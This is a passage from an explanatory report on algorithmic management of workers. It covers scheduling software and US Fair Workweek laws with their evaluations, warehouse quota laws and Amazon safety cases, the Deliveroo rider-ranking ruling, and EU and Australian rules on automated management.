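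If a manager schedules four people to unload a delivery on Tuesday morning and it comes on Wednesday, two workers may lose their Tuesday shift and two others may be asked to come in on Wednesday. An accurate delivery date would have prevented these changes, but steadier customer demand or a different weight on labor cost would not. The workers can't see this difference, because their shifts would change in the same way if software were adjusting them to customer demand.

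A department that moves a promotion by three days creates an externality within the company. It gets any benefit from the move, while store managers have to redo the schedule and workers have to rearrange their week. If nobody at headquarters sees this disruption, the harm is an oversight, even though store managers know about it. It becomes a known trade-off once someone with the power to set the date learns how moving it affects the stores. Scheduling software could help by recording the reason for each late change, so that the company could count the shifts disrupted by its own decisions.

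### Why nobody had already done it

Competition between navigation apps is a large part of why a company needed an experiment to try these changes, even if their drawbacks are small. In 2018 Route Fifty reported that Alexandre Bayen of Berkeley, whose group built the Los Angeles models, wanted apps to deliberately spread drivers over different routes. He thought this would require the companies to collaborate. A Google spokesperson replied only that the company was constantly improving its algorithm to give users the best directions. Bayen later collaborated on Google's experiment.

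In the example with 1,000 drivers, the 20 who lose a minute all use the app that reroutes them, but the 980 who gain six seconds may use any app or none. If the app has 100 users, 20 of them lose a total of 20 minutes and the other 80 gain a total of only 8. The app would need 220 users, or 22% of all drivers, for its users to break even overall. A small company that tried this would make its own customers worse off while helping its competitors' customers. Google is in a better position because so many people use its maps, though even its users can open another app and see a faster route.

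Gap could keep the gains, so competition explains less there. A likelier reason is that wages are easier to see than lost sales. Every store has a record of the hours it paid for last week, but not of the shirt a customer would have bought from a less tired or more experienced assistant. A 3.3% rise in sales is also hard to spot in one store, where the weather or a nearby closure can have a larger effect. A 0.35% rise in speed is hard to spot too. Neither company could have learned the size of its gain by watching ordinary operations, and a company that doesn't expect a gain has little reason to pay for a trial.

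An employer that refuses steadier schedules because it expects them to cost money may therefore be mistaken, and evidence might be enough to change its mind. Such evidence will not help where harmful schedules really are more profitable, which could be the case for a chain with different customers or a different kind of work.

### After the experiments

Amazon's job-rotation trial suggests that a company may not keep a change even when the results are good. Arora and Kreidieh presented their experiment as a foundation for future work and did not announce that the ten cities would keep the modified routes.

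Gap had already introduced two weeks' notice and ended on-call shifts before the experiment took place. It did so under pressure from a regulator, without experimental evidence about sales. The experiment provided that evidence for the other five practices, but only over 35 weeks. Several of them also depend on a manager's continued effort. An employer can abolish on-call shifts with one instruction, but someone has to build a consistent schedule again every week. A new manager with a tight payroll budget may stop building consistent schedules even if nobody at headquarters has decided to end the practice.

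## What happened where scheduling laws took effect

Gap's managers could drop the new practices whenever they liked, but a legal requirement stays in force when an employer loses interest. San Francisco introduced the first US *Fair Workweek* law in 2015, and eight other cities and the state of Oregon have followed. The laws apply to large employers, mostly in retail and food service. In their 2026 review, Schneider and Harknett describe the rules that most of them share:

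- Employers must give workers their schedules in advance, usually by 14 days.
- An employer that changes a shift after that deadline owes the worker predictability pay.
- Workers can refuse a clopening, and earn extra if they accept one.
- Employers must offer additional hours to their current staff before hiring anyone new.

### A price on late changes

Predictability pay rules require employers to pay workers extra for late schedule changes, which used to cost most employers nothing. The amount depends on the law and the kind of change.

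| Law | Changed shift time | Canceled or shortened shift | Clopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, Oregon, Los Angeles | One hour's pay | Half pay for the lost hours | 1.5 times normal pay |
| Philadelphia | One hour's pay | Half pay for the lost hours | $40 |
| Chicago | One hour's pay | One hour's pay, or half pay for the lost hours with under 24 hours' notice | 1.25 times normal pay |
| New York City (fast food) | $10–15 | $20–75 | $100 |

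Suppose a shop in Seattle pays $18 an hour, and on a quiet day the manager considers sending a worker home three hours early. Restocking the shelves during those hours would be worth $40 to the shop. Without the law, sending the worker home saves $54 in wages, so the manager does it. The law requires the shop to pay half the wages for the lost hours, which reduces the saving to $27, so the manager keeps the worker on. If the restocking were worth only $20, the manager would still send the worker home, and the worker would lose $27. The half-pay rule therefore makes early send-homes less common but doesn't cover the worker's whole loss.

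The clopening rule is closer to a constraint, although an employer can still schedule a clopening if the worker agrees and the employer pays extra. Employers owe nothing extra for other kinds of instability, such as a different starting time every day of the week, if they post the schedule two weeks ahead. If employers respond mainly to prices, late changes and clopenings should become rarer, while irregular schedules announced on time should continue.

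### Comparing two changes

Schedules in a city may improve after a law takes effect for reasons unrelated to the law, such as a labor shortage. Most evaluations therefore use a method called *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in places without a law from the change in the place with one. If the share of workers with two weeks' notice rises from 45% to 63% in a city with a new law, and from 45% to 50% elsewhere, the estimated effect is 18 − 5 = 13 percentage points. (These numbers are illustrative.)

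The method assumes that without the law, the city would have followed the same trend as the other places. Researchers can't observe that, but with several earlier surveys they can check whether the trends matched before the law.

*Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) applied the method to five laws, in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia. It used the Shift Project's surveys of 87,123 hourly workers at 217 large companies between 2017 and 2023. Because the laws began at different times, the researchers compared workers under each law separately with workers in places that never adopted one, then averaged the five results with equal weight. They also compared workers at the same company in different places, which makes it less likely that the results reflect differences between companies.

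| Workers' experience | Before the laws | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | +13 points |
| Clopening in the past month | 45% | −8 points |
| Changed shift time in the past month | 65% | −7 points |
| Canceled shift in the past month | 15% | −3 points (not significant) |
| On-call shift in the past month | 24% | −1 point (not significant) |
| Usual weekly hours | 33.6 | −0.4 hours (not significant) |

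The result for advance notice is the most reliable. It barely changed when Schneider and colleagues tried a different statistical method, but the fall in clopenings shrank to 5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant, and the fall in changed shift times disappeared. That method could not restrict New York's comparison group to fast-food workers, the only workers there whose scheduling law they studied, which is some reason to prefer the main estimates.

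The estimates for canceled and on-call shifts are too imprecise to show that the laws had no effect. A 3-point fall in cancellations from 15% would be proportionally larger than the 7-point fall in changed shift times from 65%, but the margin of error ranges from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of between 1 and 2. The surveys also asked only whether something had happened in the past month, so they would record no improvement for a worker whose canceled shifts dropped from four a month to one.

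### Sleep and hardship in Seattle

Harknett, Schneider and Irwin studied Seattle's law in more detail in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (2021). They surveyed 754 covered workers before the law took effect and replenished the sample in each of the next two years. Their comparison group worked for the same companies in 24 other large metropolitan areas.

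The law raised the share of workers with at least two weeks' notice by 11 percentage points and lowered the share whose employer changed a shift without extra pay by 13. The share who slept well also rose by 11 points, and the share with at least one hardship, such as hunger or trouble paying bills, fell by 10. Psychological distress did not change significantly.

These effects on people's lives are surprisingly large compared with the changes in their schedules. If 11 more workers in every 100 got two weeks' notice and 11 more slept well, notice alone could explain the better sleep only if nearly everyone who gained it started sleeping well. Other improvements in schedules may also have helped, since a worker can benefit from fewer late changes without getting two weeks' notice. Chance or some other change in Seattle could also have inflated the estimates.

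Only Seattle was under the law, so the study by Harknett and colleagues cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that happened there. The study also had only one survey from before the law, so it could not check whether Seattle had been following the same trend as the other cities. A 2026 review of the study, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, rates its causal evidence as low for this second reason. In the five-law study, notice improved in all five places, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation for that improvement, but the study did not measure sleep or hardship.

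A small study in Emeryville, California, supports the finding on sleep. Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley sent daily text-message surveys to working parents of young children, some at workplaces covered by the law and some not, and 78 of them provided enough data to follow over time. According to Schneider and Harknett's review, the law reduced the chance of a schedule change on any given day by 4 percentage points, and parents had less difficulty sleeping. They worked fewer but longer days, so their total hours stayed about the same.

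Almost half of Seattle's covered workers still had less than two weeks' notice of their schedules after the law took effect. Schneider and Harknett interpret this as a sign of widespread non-compliance.

### The same software, used differently

In *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, Kwon and Raman used payroll and scheduling records from seven retail chains to study the law that took effect in Los Angeles in April 2023. Such records don't depend on workers' memories of their shifts. The share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%, and average notice rose by 1.31 days. But workers' starting times and weekly hours became no more consistent.

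All seven chains used the same commercial AI scheduling tool. Kwon and Raman report in an appendix that the tool drafts schedules three to four weeks ahead, and that none of the chains changed the tool's algorithm, forecasts or planning horizon in response to the law. The drafts were therefore already early enough to give everyone two weeks' notice. Managers caused much of the short notice by editing shifts later, and the law worked by getting them to make those edits earlier or not at all.

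The chains could also have added the fees to the software's objective. This might not have given workers much more notice, since the drafts were already early, but the program could have planned fewer short rests to avoid the clopening premium. The software also did not learn from managers' edits, so if managers kept correcting the same mistake at the last minute, the next draft would contain it again.

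Kwon and Raman had data from 21,000 stores, but only 175 were in Los Angeles, and these may not resemble stores elsewhere. The city also raised its minimum wage three months after the law began, but an earlier increase, in 2022, had no effect on notice, which suggests that the law caused the improvement. Notice improved gradually from the second month and leveled off around the fifteenth, as it might if managers were learning the rules. Kwon discloses consulting income from some of the retailers' suppliers, though not from the retailers.

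Schneider, Harknett and colleagues also surveyed 1,478 California retail workers and found much larger effects of the same law. The share of workers with less than two weeks' notice fell by 18 percentage points. On-call shifts fell by 22 points, cancellations by 17 and clopenings by 32, but changes in shift times did not fall.

The survey's estimated 32-point drop in clopenings is hard to believe at face value. Only 42% of service workers nationally had worked one in the past month, so a drop that large would mean the law eliminated most of them, and the payroll data show no change. The two sources cover different employers and measure clopenings differently. The survey recorded whether a worker had worked any, while the payroll records give the share of shifts separated by less than ten hours' rest. Even so, the records are probably a better guide to the seven chains than the survey, which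 included few covered workers, is to the whole city. Schneider and Harknett describe the survey's estimates as imprecise.

### Hours, jobs and who gets them

Business groups warn that employers will respond to the fees by offering fewer hours or hiring fewer people. This is plausible, because a manager who has to pay to cancel a shift may avoid scheduling it. But a manager also has to pay to add hours late, which is a reason to schedule more people from the start. Because these incentives conflict, theory alone does not predict whether hours will rise or fall.

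The strongest evidence of harm comes from Yelowitz (2022), who used a government household survey to study the laws in San Francisco, Seattle, Oregon and New York City. Part-time work rose by 9 points relative to full-time work, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs. The survey does not record where people work, so Yelowitz assumed that they worked in the city where they lived, and he guessed from their industry whether a law covered them. Random errors in these assumptions usually make an effect look smaller, so they do not explain why he found such a large one. A different change in those cities at the same time could explain it.

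The five-law study's finding on hours only weakly contradicts Yelowitz's. If 9% of workers dropped from 38 hours a week to 25, average hours would fall by about 1.2. The estimate from Schneider and colleagues allows for a loss of up to about 1.8 hours, so it can't rule this out. Payroll data from Los Angeles provide a better test. They show no rise in part-timers' share of scheduled hours and are precise enough to exclude a rise of 9 points. However, Los Angeles was not one of Yelowitz's four places, and the seven large chains in the data, which have scheduling software, may find it easier to comply than other employers.

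In Oregon, Gruber (2026) found no overall effect on employment or hours. But in some of her models, men's employment, hours and earnings rose slightly at grocery and food-service employers while women's fell, especially among new hires. Schneider and Harknett's review mentions two possible reasons. Managers may see men as easier to schedule within the rules, or men may be more willing to accept schedule changes that break them. Either way, the law would have unintentionally harmed some of the people it was meant to help, and an average over all workers would not show it. Across the five laws, the share of covered workers with children rose slightly. This is some evidence that employers did not generally avoid people with family commitments, but it does not explain the results for women in Oregon.

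An early version of Kwon and Raman's paper reported that hiring fell by 12% in Philadelphia. The city's scheduling law took effect in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when many shops were closed, so the figure is weak evidence about the law. After reviewers raised this problem, Kwon and Raman removed both Philadelphia and Chicago from the paper. They found no fall in hiring in Los Angeles.

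Pickens and Sojourner (2025), in *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes*, found no effect on employment in New York City's fast-food restaurants. They compared these restaurants with a mix of other places and industries, weighted so that its employment had followed a similar path before the law. Employers ignoring the law could also produce this result, but that is less likely in New York, where the five-law study found the largest improvements in schedules.

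### When the employer does not pay

The evidence fits the prediction about prices fairly well. Advance notice improved most, and clopenings and late changes probably fell. The consistency of starting times, which carries no price in Los Angeles, did not improve. The rule about offering extra hours to current staff seems to have had little effect. In Los Angeles an employer only has to post the offer for 72 hours before hiring, so compliance costs almost nothing even if nobody sees the offer.

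Cancellations and on-call shifts are the main exceptions, since most of the laws put a price on them. The estimates are imprecise, but another possible reason is that employers often do not pay. Lambert, Henly and colleagues (2025), in *How are Municipal Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground*, surveyed retail and food-service workers in and around Chicago, Seattle and New York City. Equitable Growth's *Payment for schedule changes under Fair Workweek laws in three U.S. cities* reports what 1,781 of them said about pay for their most recent change:

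| Change by the manager | Covered workers who received extra or partial pay | Compared with workers outside the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, additional or different shift | About 60% | Odds more than twice as high |
| Shift canceled ahead of time | Almost three-quarters | Similar |
| Sent home early | About a third | Similar |

In the quiet shop example, the fee for sending a worker home was $27. If the shop pays it only a third of the time, the average cost is $9. Sending the worker home then saves $45 on average, more than the $40 of restocking, so the manager does it despite the fee. If the shop would have paid that third of workers anyway, as the comparison with uncovered workers suggests, the law has added nothing to the cost. The same applies to cancellations, since most employers not covered by the laws already paid something for them.

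Many managers in Seattle thought they could avoid owing compensation by asking for volunteers to leave early, but the law requires payment whenever the manager makes the request. Employers there do owe nothing for a longer shift if a worker volunteers after the manager has asked several people at once. This exemption excluded 38% of the covered Seattle workers whose shifts a manager had extended from compensation. Los Angeles exempts changes that the worker initiates, but Kwon and Raman could not tell from their records whether a "voluntary" change was the worker's idea or the manager's. Advance notice increased less for part-time workers in Los Angeles than for full-time workers, perhaps because part-time workers needed the hours too badly to refuse a shift offered at short notice.

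A worker who accepts a late schedule change for extra pay may be satisfied with the change. One Seattle manager told interviewers that the extra pay made her store reluctant to extend shifts, while another described it as a perk that persuaded people to stay.

Petrucci and colleagues concluded from 98 interviews in Oregon that the state's scheduling law was broadly ineffective. An earlier account of 75 of the workers, which Harknett and colleagues summarize, was more mixed. It found that employers gave more notice and more rest between shifts, but still changed schedules late without paying workers for the changes.

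Differences between cities can be used to compare the effects of prices and enforcement. The gain in notice ranged from 5 points in Philadelphia to 25 in New York City, although both laws require two weeks. Clopenings also fell most in New York, by 15 points, compared with 2 in Chicago. Price could explain that difference, because New York's fee is $100, while Chicago's premium is $32 for an eight-hour shift at $16 an hour. But New York charges only $10 to $15 for changing a shift's time, which is no more than an hour's pay in most of the other places, and late changes also fell most there.

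Schneider and colleagues suggest that stronger enforcement explains the difference. New York's labor agency has won the largest settlements under any of these laws, including $38 million from Starbucks. In Los Angeles, by contrast, a worker must notify the employer in writing and give it 15 days to fix the violation before filing a complaint.

This explanation rests largely on fast-food workers in one city. Lambert and colleagues also found that the difference in notice between covered and uncovered workers came mainly from Seattle, and that most workers in New York and Chicago still had less than two weeks' notice. Both findings about New York could be right if few of its fast-food workers had two weeks' notice before the law. If the share rose from 20% to 45%, for example, that would be a gain of 25 points, but most workers would still have less than two weeks' notice. Lambert and colleagues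 had no data from before the laws, so they could not measure such a gain.

Evidence from New York may eventually show whether a law can also make schedules more consistent. Since 2021, fast-food employers there have had to give workers regular schedules, and they cannot cut a worker's hours by more than 15% without consent or a genuine economic reason. The effect of this rule is still unknown, because the five-law study did not measure how regular schedules were and Kwon and Raman did not study New York.

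## Court cases, inspections and rules on changing the software

New York City enforced its Fair Workweek law, including its rule on regular schedules, in a case against Starbucks. The city's labor agency began investigating in 2022 after dozens of workers complained, and found more than half a million violations. Most workers had never received a regular schedule, and stores had often cut people's hours by more than 15%. In December 2025 Starbucks agreed to pay $35.5 million to more than 15,000 workers, generally $50 for each week they worked between July 2021 and July 2024. Penalties and costs came to another $3.4 million.

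Compensation to the workers comes to at most $71 per violation. The law's fees for late schedule changes range from $10 to $75, and the fee for a clopening is $100. The comparison is loose because some violations, such as never issuing a regular schedule, carry no such fee. But an employer that waits for the city to act may pay little more than one that pays the fees on time. If the city never reaches most offenders, employers that wait pay less on average.

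Starbucks must also follow the law from now on, which limits the schedules it can use, but it can keep minimizing labor cost within that limit. In other cases, affected people have sought information about how a system judges them, the reversal of a single decision, or a say in how the employer designs the system.

### Written quotas

Seven US states have passed laws on warehouse quotas. *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, a summary by the law firm Littler, describes how New York and Minnesota followed California with their own laws in 2023, as did Washington in 2024 and Oregon in 2025. Connecticut's governor signed a similar law in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut's Lamont Signs Bill Limiting Warehouse Worker Quotas* (2026). The Rhode Island Governor's Office counts its state as the seventh.

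Rhode Island's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must give each new worker a written description of every quota and the penalty for missing it. They must announce a new or changed quota at least two days ahead, and cannot discipline anyone under it until two days after the announcement. Like California's law, the act bans quotas that prevent breaks or compliance with safety rules.

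Workers can also ask for their own speed data and for combined data on comparable workers in the same building, and the employer has 21 days to answer. California's law is narrower. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, a worker must believe that a quota interfered with breaks or safety to request data, and receives only their own data from the last 90 days.

Data on colleagues' work rates can matter a great deal in a dispute. Suppose the quota is 300 items an hour over nine hours of work, or 2,700 in all. A worker who handles 310 an hour at the station but spends 20 minutes going to the bathroom finishes about 2,687 and misses the quota by 13. She can argue that the quota is unlawful because using the bathroom made her miss it. The employer can reply that anyone working at 320 an hour would have met it with time to spare, even with the same break. The Rhode Island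 law does not specify how fast a worker must go between breaks, so the dispute depends on whether 310 is a reasonable pace. Her case is much stronger if most of her colleagues also work at about that pace.

These laws fit a fixed target better than a comparison between colleagues. They define a quota as a specified speed or amount of work that a worker must reach within a set time or risk punishment. Amazon has described a weekly comparison in which the slowest 5% may get a write-up. If the company computes the cutoff from that week's speeds, it cannot announce the number two days ahead. A court could conclude that such a comparison breaks the notice rule, or that it is not a quota. The second reading would leave workers without protection from a standard that rises when everyone speeds up.

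The definition also leaves out pressure that carries no punishment, so a workstation game that encourages faster packing is not a quota if workers can ignore it without penalty, even when it raises the pace as much as a quota would. But a requirement can be a quota without specifying a number of tasks. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, having to clear packages from a conveyor belt at the belt's speed counts as a quota, so an employer cannot avoid the law by letting a machine set the pace.

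### Complaints, letters and fines

The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report* describes the first year of enforcement. By December 19, 2022, the office had received 168 reports of violations, many of which contained several allegations. In 93 reports, the allegation was that a quota prevented compliance with safety standards, in 87 that it prevented use of the bathroom, and in 75 that it prevented meal breaks. Sixty-eight alleged that the employer had not described the quota. Only two workers had filed complaints of retaliation.

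The office also wrote to 1,105 warehouse employers that the law probably covered, asking for their quotas, and 361 replied. Investigators then visited 654 of the others, with about 90 still to visit, and issued 550 demands for documents. So the state spent much of the year finding out what the quotas were, although the law had required employers to put them in writing by the end of January.

In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Inspectors had counted 59,017 violations in less than five months, at $100 each. The fine did not depend on whether the pace was too fast, and Amazon could have avoided it by accurately describing the quotas to workers in writing, without changing them. The company appealed.

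The California Labor Commissioner's Office had no results on injuries at that stage. It had listed warehouses with injury rates at least 1.5 times the average but did not yet have their quotas. Complaints and fines can't show whether the law made anyone safer. Researchers could compare changes in injury rates between states, as others did for scheduling laws, because the states adopted their laws at different times and large employers already file injury figures for each site. But Amazon may use the same standards everywhere. If it eased them nationwide in response to California's law, injuries would fall equally in all states, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the law had no effect.

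New York went further than written quotas with a second law, passed in 2024. It requires large warehouse operators to hire safety experts to assess injury risk and to carry out the experts' recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Amazon warehouses at forefront of worker safety legal push* (2025). An expert could in principle recommend a slower pace, which the employer would have to adopt. But the employer chooses and pays the expert, and the article describes an industry-led legal challenge to the law.

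Workers quoted in a December 2026 article by the Open Society Foundations say neither New York law has changed much at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island. They accuse the company of sidestepping one law and ignoring the other. One of them, Wajdy Bzezi, woke up in 2024 unable to open his hand after repeatedly grabbing items from a metal shelf. He was out of work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments. The foundation supports the union's work on this issue, so its account is sympathetic.

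On October 6, 2026, a coalition of labor and community groups asked the state to investigate Amazon, according to the International Brotherhood of Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). The state opened an investigation at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in early November, which the union's recording secretary, Sultana Hossain, called "just a start." New York's quota law had by then been in force for more than three years.

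### Washington's case about the pace of work

Quota laws allow any pace that lets workers take their breaks and follow safety rules. Washington State tried to challenge the pace itself under its general safety law. Its inspectors began examining an Amazon warehouse in Kent in September 2021 and cited the company in March 2022. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022) reports that 10 of the 12 work processes inspectors evaluated created a serious risk of injury to the back, shoulders, wrists or knees. The department blamed repetitive lifting, carrying and twisting at too fast a pace.

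The department classed the violation as willful because it had already cited Amazon for similar hazards at three sites in the state. It fined the company $60,000 and gave it 60 days to submit a plan. Its suggestions included height-adjustable platforms, powered equipment for heavy pallets and "a safe pace of work for each process." With that last suggestion, the department came closer to asking Amazon to change its standard than anything in the quota laws did.

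In another citation, about drivers loading vans in Sumner, the department said the pace made it "impractical for workers to follow Amazon's safety training", according to The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says*. Amazon disputed this and appealed. If the department was right, Amazon set a work rate that didn't leave enough time to follow its own training. Suppose a worker handles 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and lifting properly adds two seconds per item. The rate then falls to about 257 items an hour. If the company still expects 300, workers can meet the rate only by skipping the proper lift.

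Amazon appealed four citations covering three facilities. After months of testimony, Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals dismissed all four in July 2024. According to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), he found that Amazon had a robust safety program and that the department had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. The department asked the board to review the decision, arguing that it had never prosecuted a case with remotely similar injury levels. The board refused in October without giving detailed reasons. The department then planned to go to superior court, where a judge can decide the case again from the same record.

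A warehouse's overall injury rate does not show which jobs injured people or how many would have been hurt at a slower pace. Amazon's two research teams disagreed about this for similar reasons. Only Amazon can run the trial that would settle the question, and it has little reason to do so if it expects an inspector to use the results. The board's decision therefore means only that the department failed to prove its case, not that the pace was safe.

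The federal safety regulator, OSHA, settled its own cases against Amazon in December 2024. The US Department of Labor announced that Amazon would take ergonomic measures at facilities nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Boost Worker Safety Nationwide to Settle OSHA Cases* quotes Amazon as saying that OSHA withdrew nine of its ten citations and the company accepted the other, for a site in Illinois.

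Under the settlement, each site has someone responsible for ergonomics. Workers can report concerns anonymously, but they have no power over the number of items the company expects them to handle. Occupational Health & Safety's *Amazon Will Implement Nationwide Ergonomic Safety Measures Following DOL Settlement* (2024) adds that Amazon and OSHA must meet twice a year to review injury trends and pilot projects. These meetings give OSHA regular access to the kind of internal evidence that the Senate committee had to request one document at a time.

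### Limits on what the system may measure

In December 2023 France's data regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million under data-protection law, partly over the indicators that flagged very quick scans and ten-minute gaps. The regulator argued that timing interruptions so precisely could force workers to justify every short break. It did not have to show that anyone had been injured, the point on which Washington's inspectors lost their case. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, later reversed the finding that the indicators were unlawful.

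Banning an indicator can be a strong remedy, because managers cannot push workers to improve a number that nobody collects. But managers may switch to another number, such as items per hour, which falls when someone pauses for ten minutes. Collecting less data can also leave workers with less evidence. In Rhode Island, a worker who wants to prove that a quota leaves no time for breaks will rely on timing records much like the ones the French regulator objected to. The quota laws also let an employer that does not monitor speed refuse a request for speed data. Workers could benefit from both kinds of rule if employers kept detailed records only for the worker's use and showed managers less precise ones, but neither kind requires this.

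### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

On December 31, 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled on software that ranked Deliveroo's delivery riders. Riders booked the coming week's sessions on Mondays. Those with the best scores could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m., when few good sessions remained. The score combined participation at the busiest times with "reliability", which fell when a rider missed a booked session or canceled less than 24 hours before it.

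The software treated all missed sessions alike. If two riders each booked 20 sessions and missed one, both attended 95% of them, even if one overslept and the other was on strike. Three Italian unions argued that this discriminated against riders who went on strike. The court agreed, and described the same problem for riders who were ill or had to look after a child. Applying the same rule to everybody was no defense, because the rule did more harm to people who missed work for legally protected reasons.

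The reliability score was a proxy for whether a rider would turn up, and it may have predicted that well, because a rider who joins one strike may well join the next. Better prediction would therefore have made the discrimination worse, and the remedy was to leave some true information out of the score.

The court also noted that Deliveroo made exceptions for certain injuries at work and for faults in its own app. The company could evidently consider the reasons for an absence when it chose to. Its treatment of other absences is therefore hard to explain as a technical limit or a simple oversight, although the company may not have thought about strikes when it designed the score.

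The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publicize the decision. Deliveroo had replaced the booking system about two months before the ruling, so the ruling did not cause the score's removal. Its main practical effect was as a warning to other companies that a ranking can be unlawful even if it contains no information about strikes, illness or children.

### A human decision about one worker

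European data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people and gives those people a right to have a human intervene. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, extends these protections for people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of important decisions and request a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

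Two weeks is much shorter than the years that the American cases took, but a review changes the outcome for only one person. Suppose 400 people do the same job at a warehouse and the slowest 5%, or 20 people, get a write-up each week. If one of them persuades a manager that a broken scanner caused the delay, either 19 write-ups remain or the next-slowest worker gets the twentieth, and the system still selects another 20 people the following week.

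Adams-Prassl (2025), an Oxford law professor whose group influenced parts of the directive, asks whether a right to a human decision should exist. One reason for doubt is that the reviewer may see only the score. If a manager knows only that a rider was late on 30% of orders, and company policy is to suspend riders above 25%, the manager will usually make the same decision as the software. The rider needs a reviewer who knows that the deadlines were too short and has the authority to disregard them.

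*Regulating AI at Work* (2026), from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, lists among workers' rights a right to accurate decisions based on "valid algorithmic management processes." This right would help the Amazon workers who lost their jobs because of errors in the records while they were on approved medical leave. It would do less for a worker whom the software accurately identifies as slower than a dangerous required pace, unless a "valid" process must also have an acceptable aim.

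Reviews could still reveal a fault in the system if someone counted how often each problem came up. If 30 of 40 successful appeals in a month involved broken scanners, the obvious remedy would be to stop timing workers when a scanner fails. The directive makes some use of what reviews find. A platform that finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights must take steps to prevent more of them, including changing the system or ending its use if appropriate.

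### Duties to design the system differently

The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Platforms may not use such systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. They must consult workers' representatives before introducing a system or changing it substantially, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help the representatives. A rider could have objected to a shrinking delivery deadline much more effectively during such a consultation than after being fined for lateness.

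Consultation does not give workers a veto, and the health and consultation protections apply only to riders who count as employees. The directive makes it easier for riders to claim that status, but platforms can contest the claim. National laws were not due until December 2026, so the effect of these duties on riders' deadlines and rankings is still unknown.

The directive covers digital labor platforms, so most warehouses and shops fall outside it. This is a large gap because the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) estimates that workers' exposure to algorithmic management across the economy could rise from 42.3% to 55.5% in the medium term. Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management* reports that some people in Europe want similar rules for all workplaces. It also reports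 that unions see transparency as only a starting point and want to negotiate over how employers develop and use the software. Some collective agreements already include clauses on this.

New South Wales, Australia, has instead added rules on software to its general workplace safety law, which covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. A business that assigns work through a digital system must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the way work is assigned does not endanger workers' health. It must consider whether the system creates excessive workloads, uses unreasonable performance measures or monitors people too closely. The law also allows union officials to inspect a system when they suspect a breach.

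A "reasonably practicable" standard lets an employer weigh safety against cost, but an inspector or court can overrule the employer by deciding that it could have afforded a slower rate and should have adopted one. A company that had already calculated how much a slower rate would reduce injuries, as Amazon did in Project Elderwand, would then find it harder to argue that it could not have known a slower rate would help. Such a company might stop making these calculations, but a duty to assess the risk, like the one in New York's 2024 law, makes that harder.

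Inspectors' access to the software may prove as important as the legal duty. Washington's inspectors could watch people lift boxes, but someone checking whether software assigns excessive work also needs its settings, its targets and a record of what it proposed. A setting such as a weight of 70 on labor cost means little by itself, so the inspector would have to rerun last month's schedule with a different weight and see whether the workload changed.

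### Turning a law into software

*Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2025) examines why scheduling software and scheduling law are hard to align. The researchers interviewed people who enforce scheduling laws or must comply with them, including regulators, advocates and defense attorneys. They argue that earlier work on aligning software with the law covered only one part of a longer process, in which someone translates the legal rule into something a program can apply, managers use the program, and an agency enforces the rule.

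Some legal rules are easy to write into software. A program can check for two weeks' notice by comparing the date of a change with the date of the shift. In some cities, predictability pay depends on whether the worker really volunteered for the change, which the program cannot check. It could show the manager a box to tick if the change was the worker's idea, but the store saves money whenever the manager ticks it, and the worker may never see the box.

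Managers can also edit a lawful draft schedule into one that breaks the law, as they often did at the seven retail chains in Los Angeles. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that its program complies with the law while stores that use it break the law every week. A warning before each late edit might help, and so might charging the predictability pay to the store's budget as soon as the manager saves the edit, but the employer decides whether to turn these features on.

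Enforcement relies on the same records. If an investigator asks for all late changes without predictability pay, and the manager has wrongly marked 40 of 50 changes as voluntary, the records will show only ten possible violations. Asking workers to confirm each voluntary change on their phones would make the records more accurate, but a worker who needs the hours may still confirm a change that the manager pressed them to accept.

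The rules that matter most to workers may be among the hardest to program. New York lets fast-food employers cut regular hours substantially if they have a genuine economic reason, and someone has to judge whether a slow month qualifies. A legislature can avoid the need for such judgments by writing simpler rules, such as a flat fee for every late change, no matter who asked for it. That fee would be easy to calculate and hard to evade, but to avoid paying it, an employer might refuse to let a parent swap shifts to attend a school appointment.

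### Who has to act, and how long it takes

| Case | Who started it | Time taken | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and Amazon's quotas | State investigators | More than two years from the law taking effect to the fine | Fine for missing notices; no order to lower the rate |
| New York and JFK8 | Union and its allies | More than three years from the first law taking effect to an investigation | None yet |
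| Washington and Amazon's pace | State inspectors | Three years from inspection to the board's final refusal | None; board dismissed all four citations |
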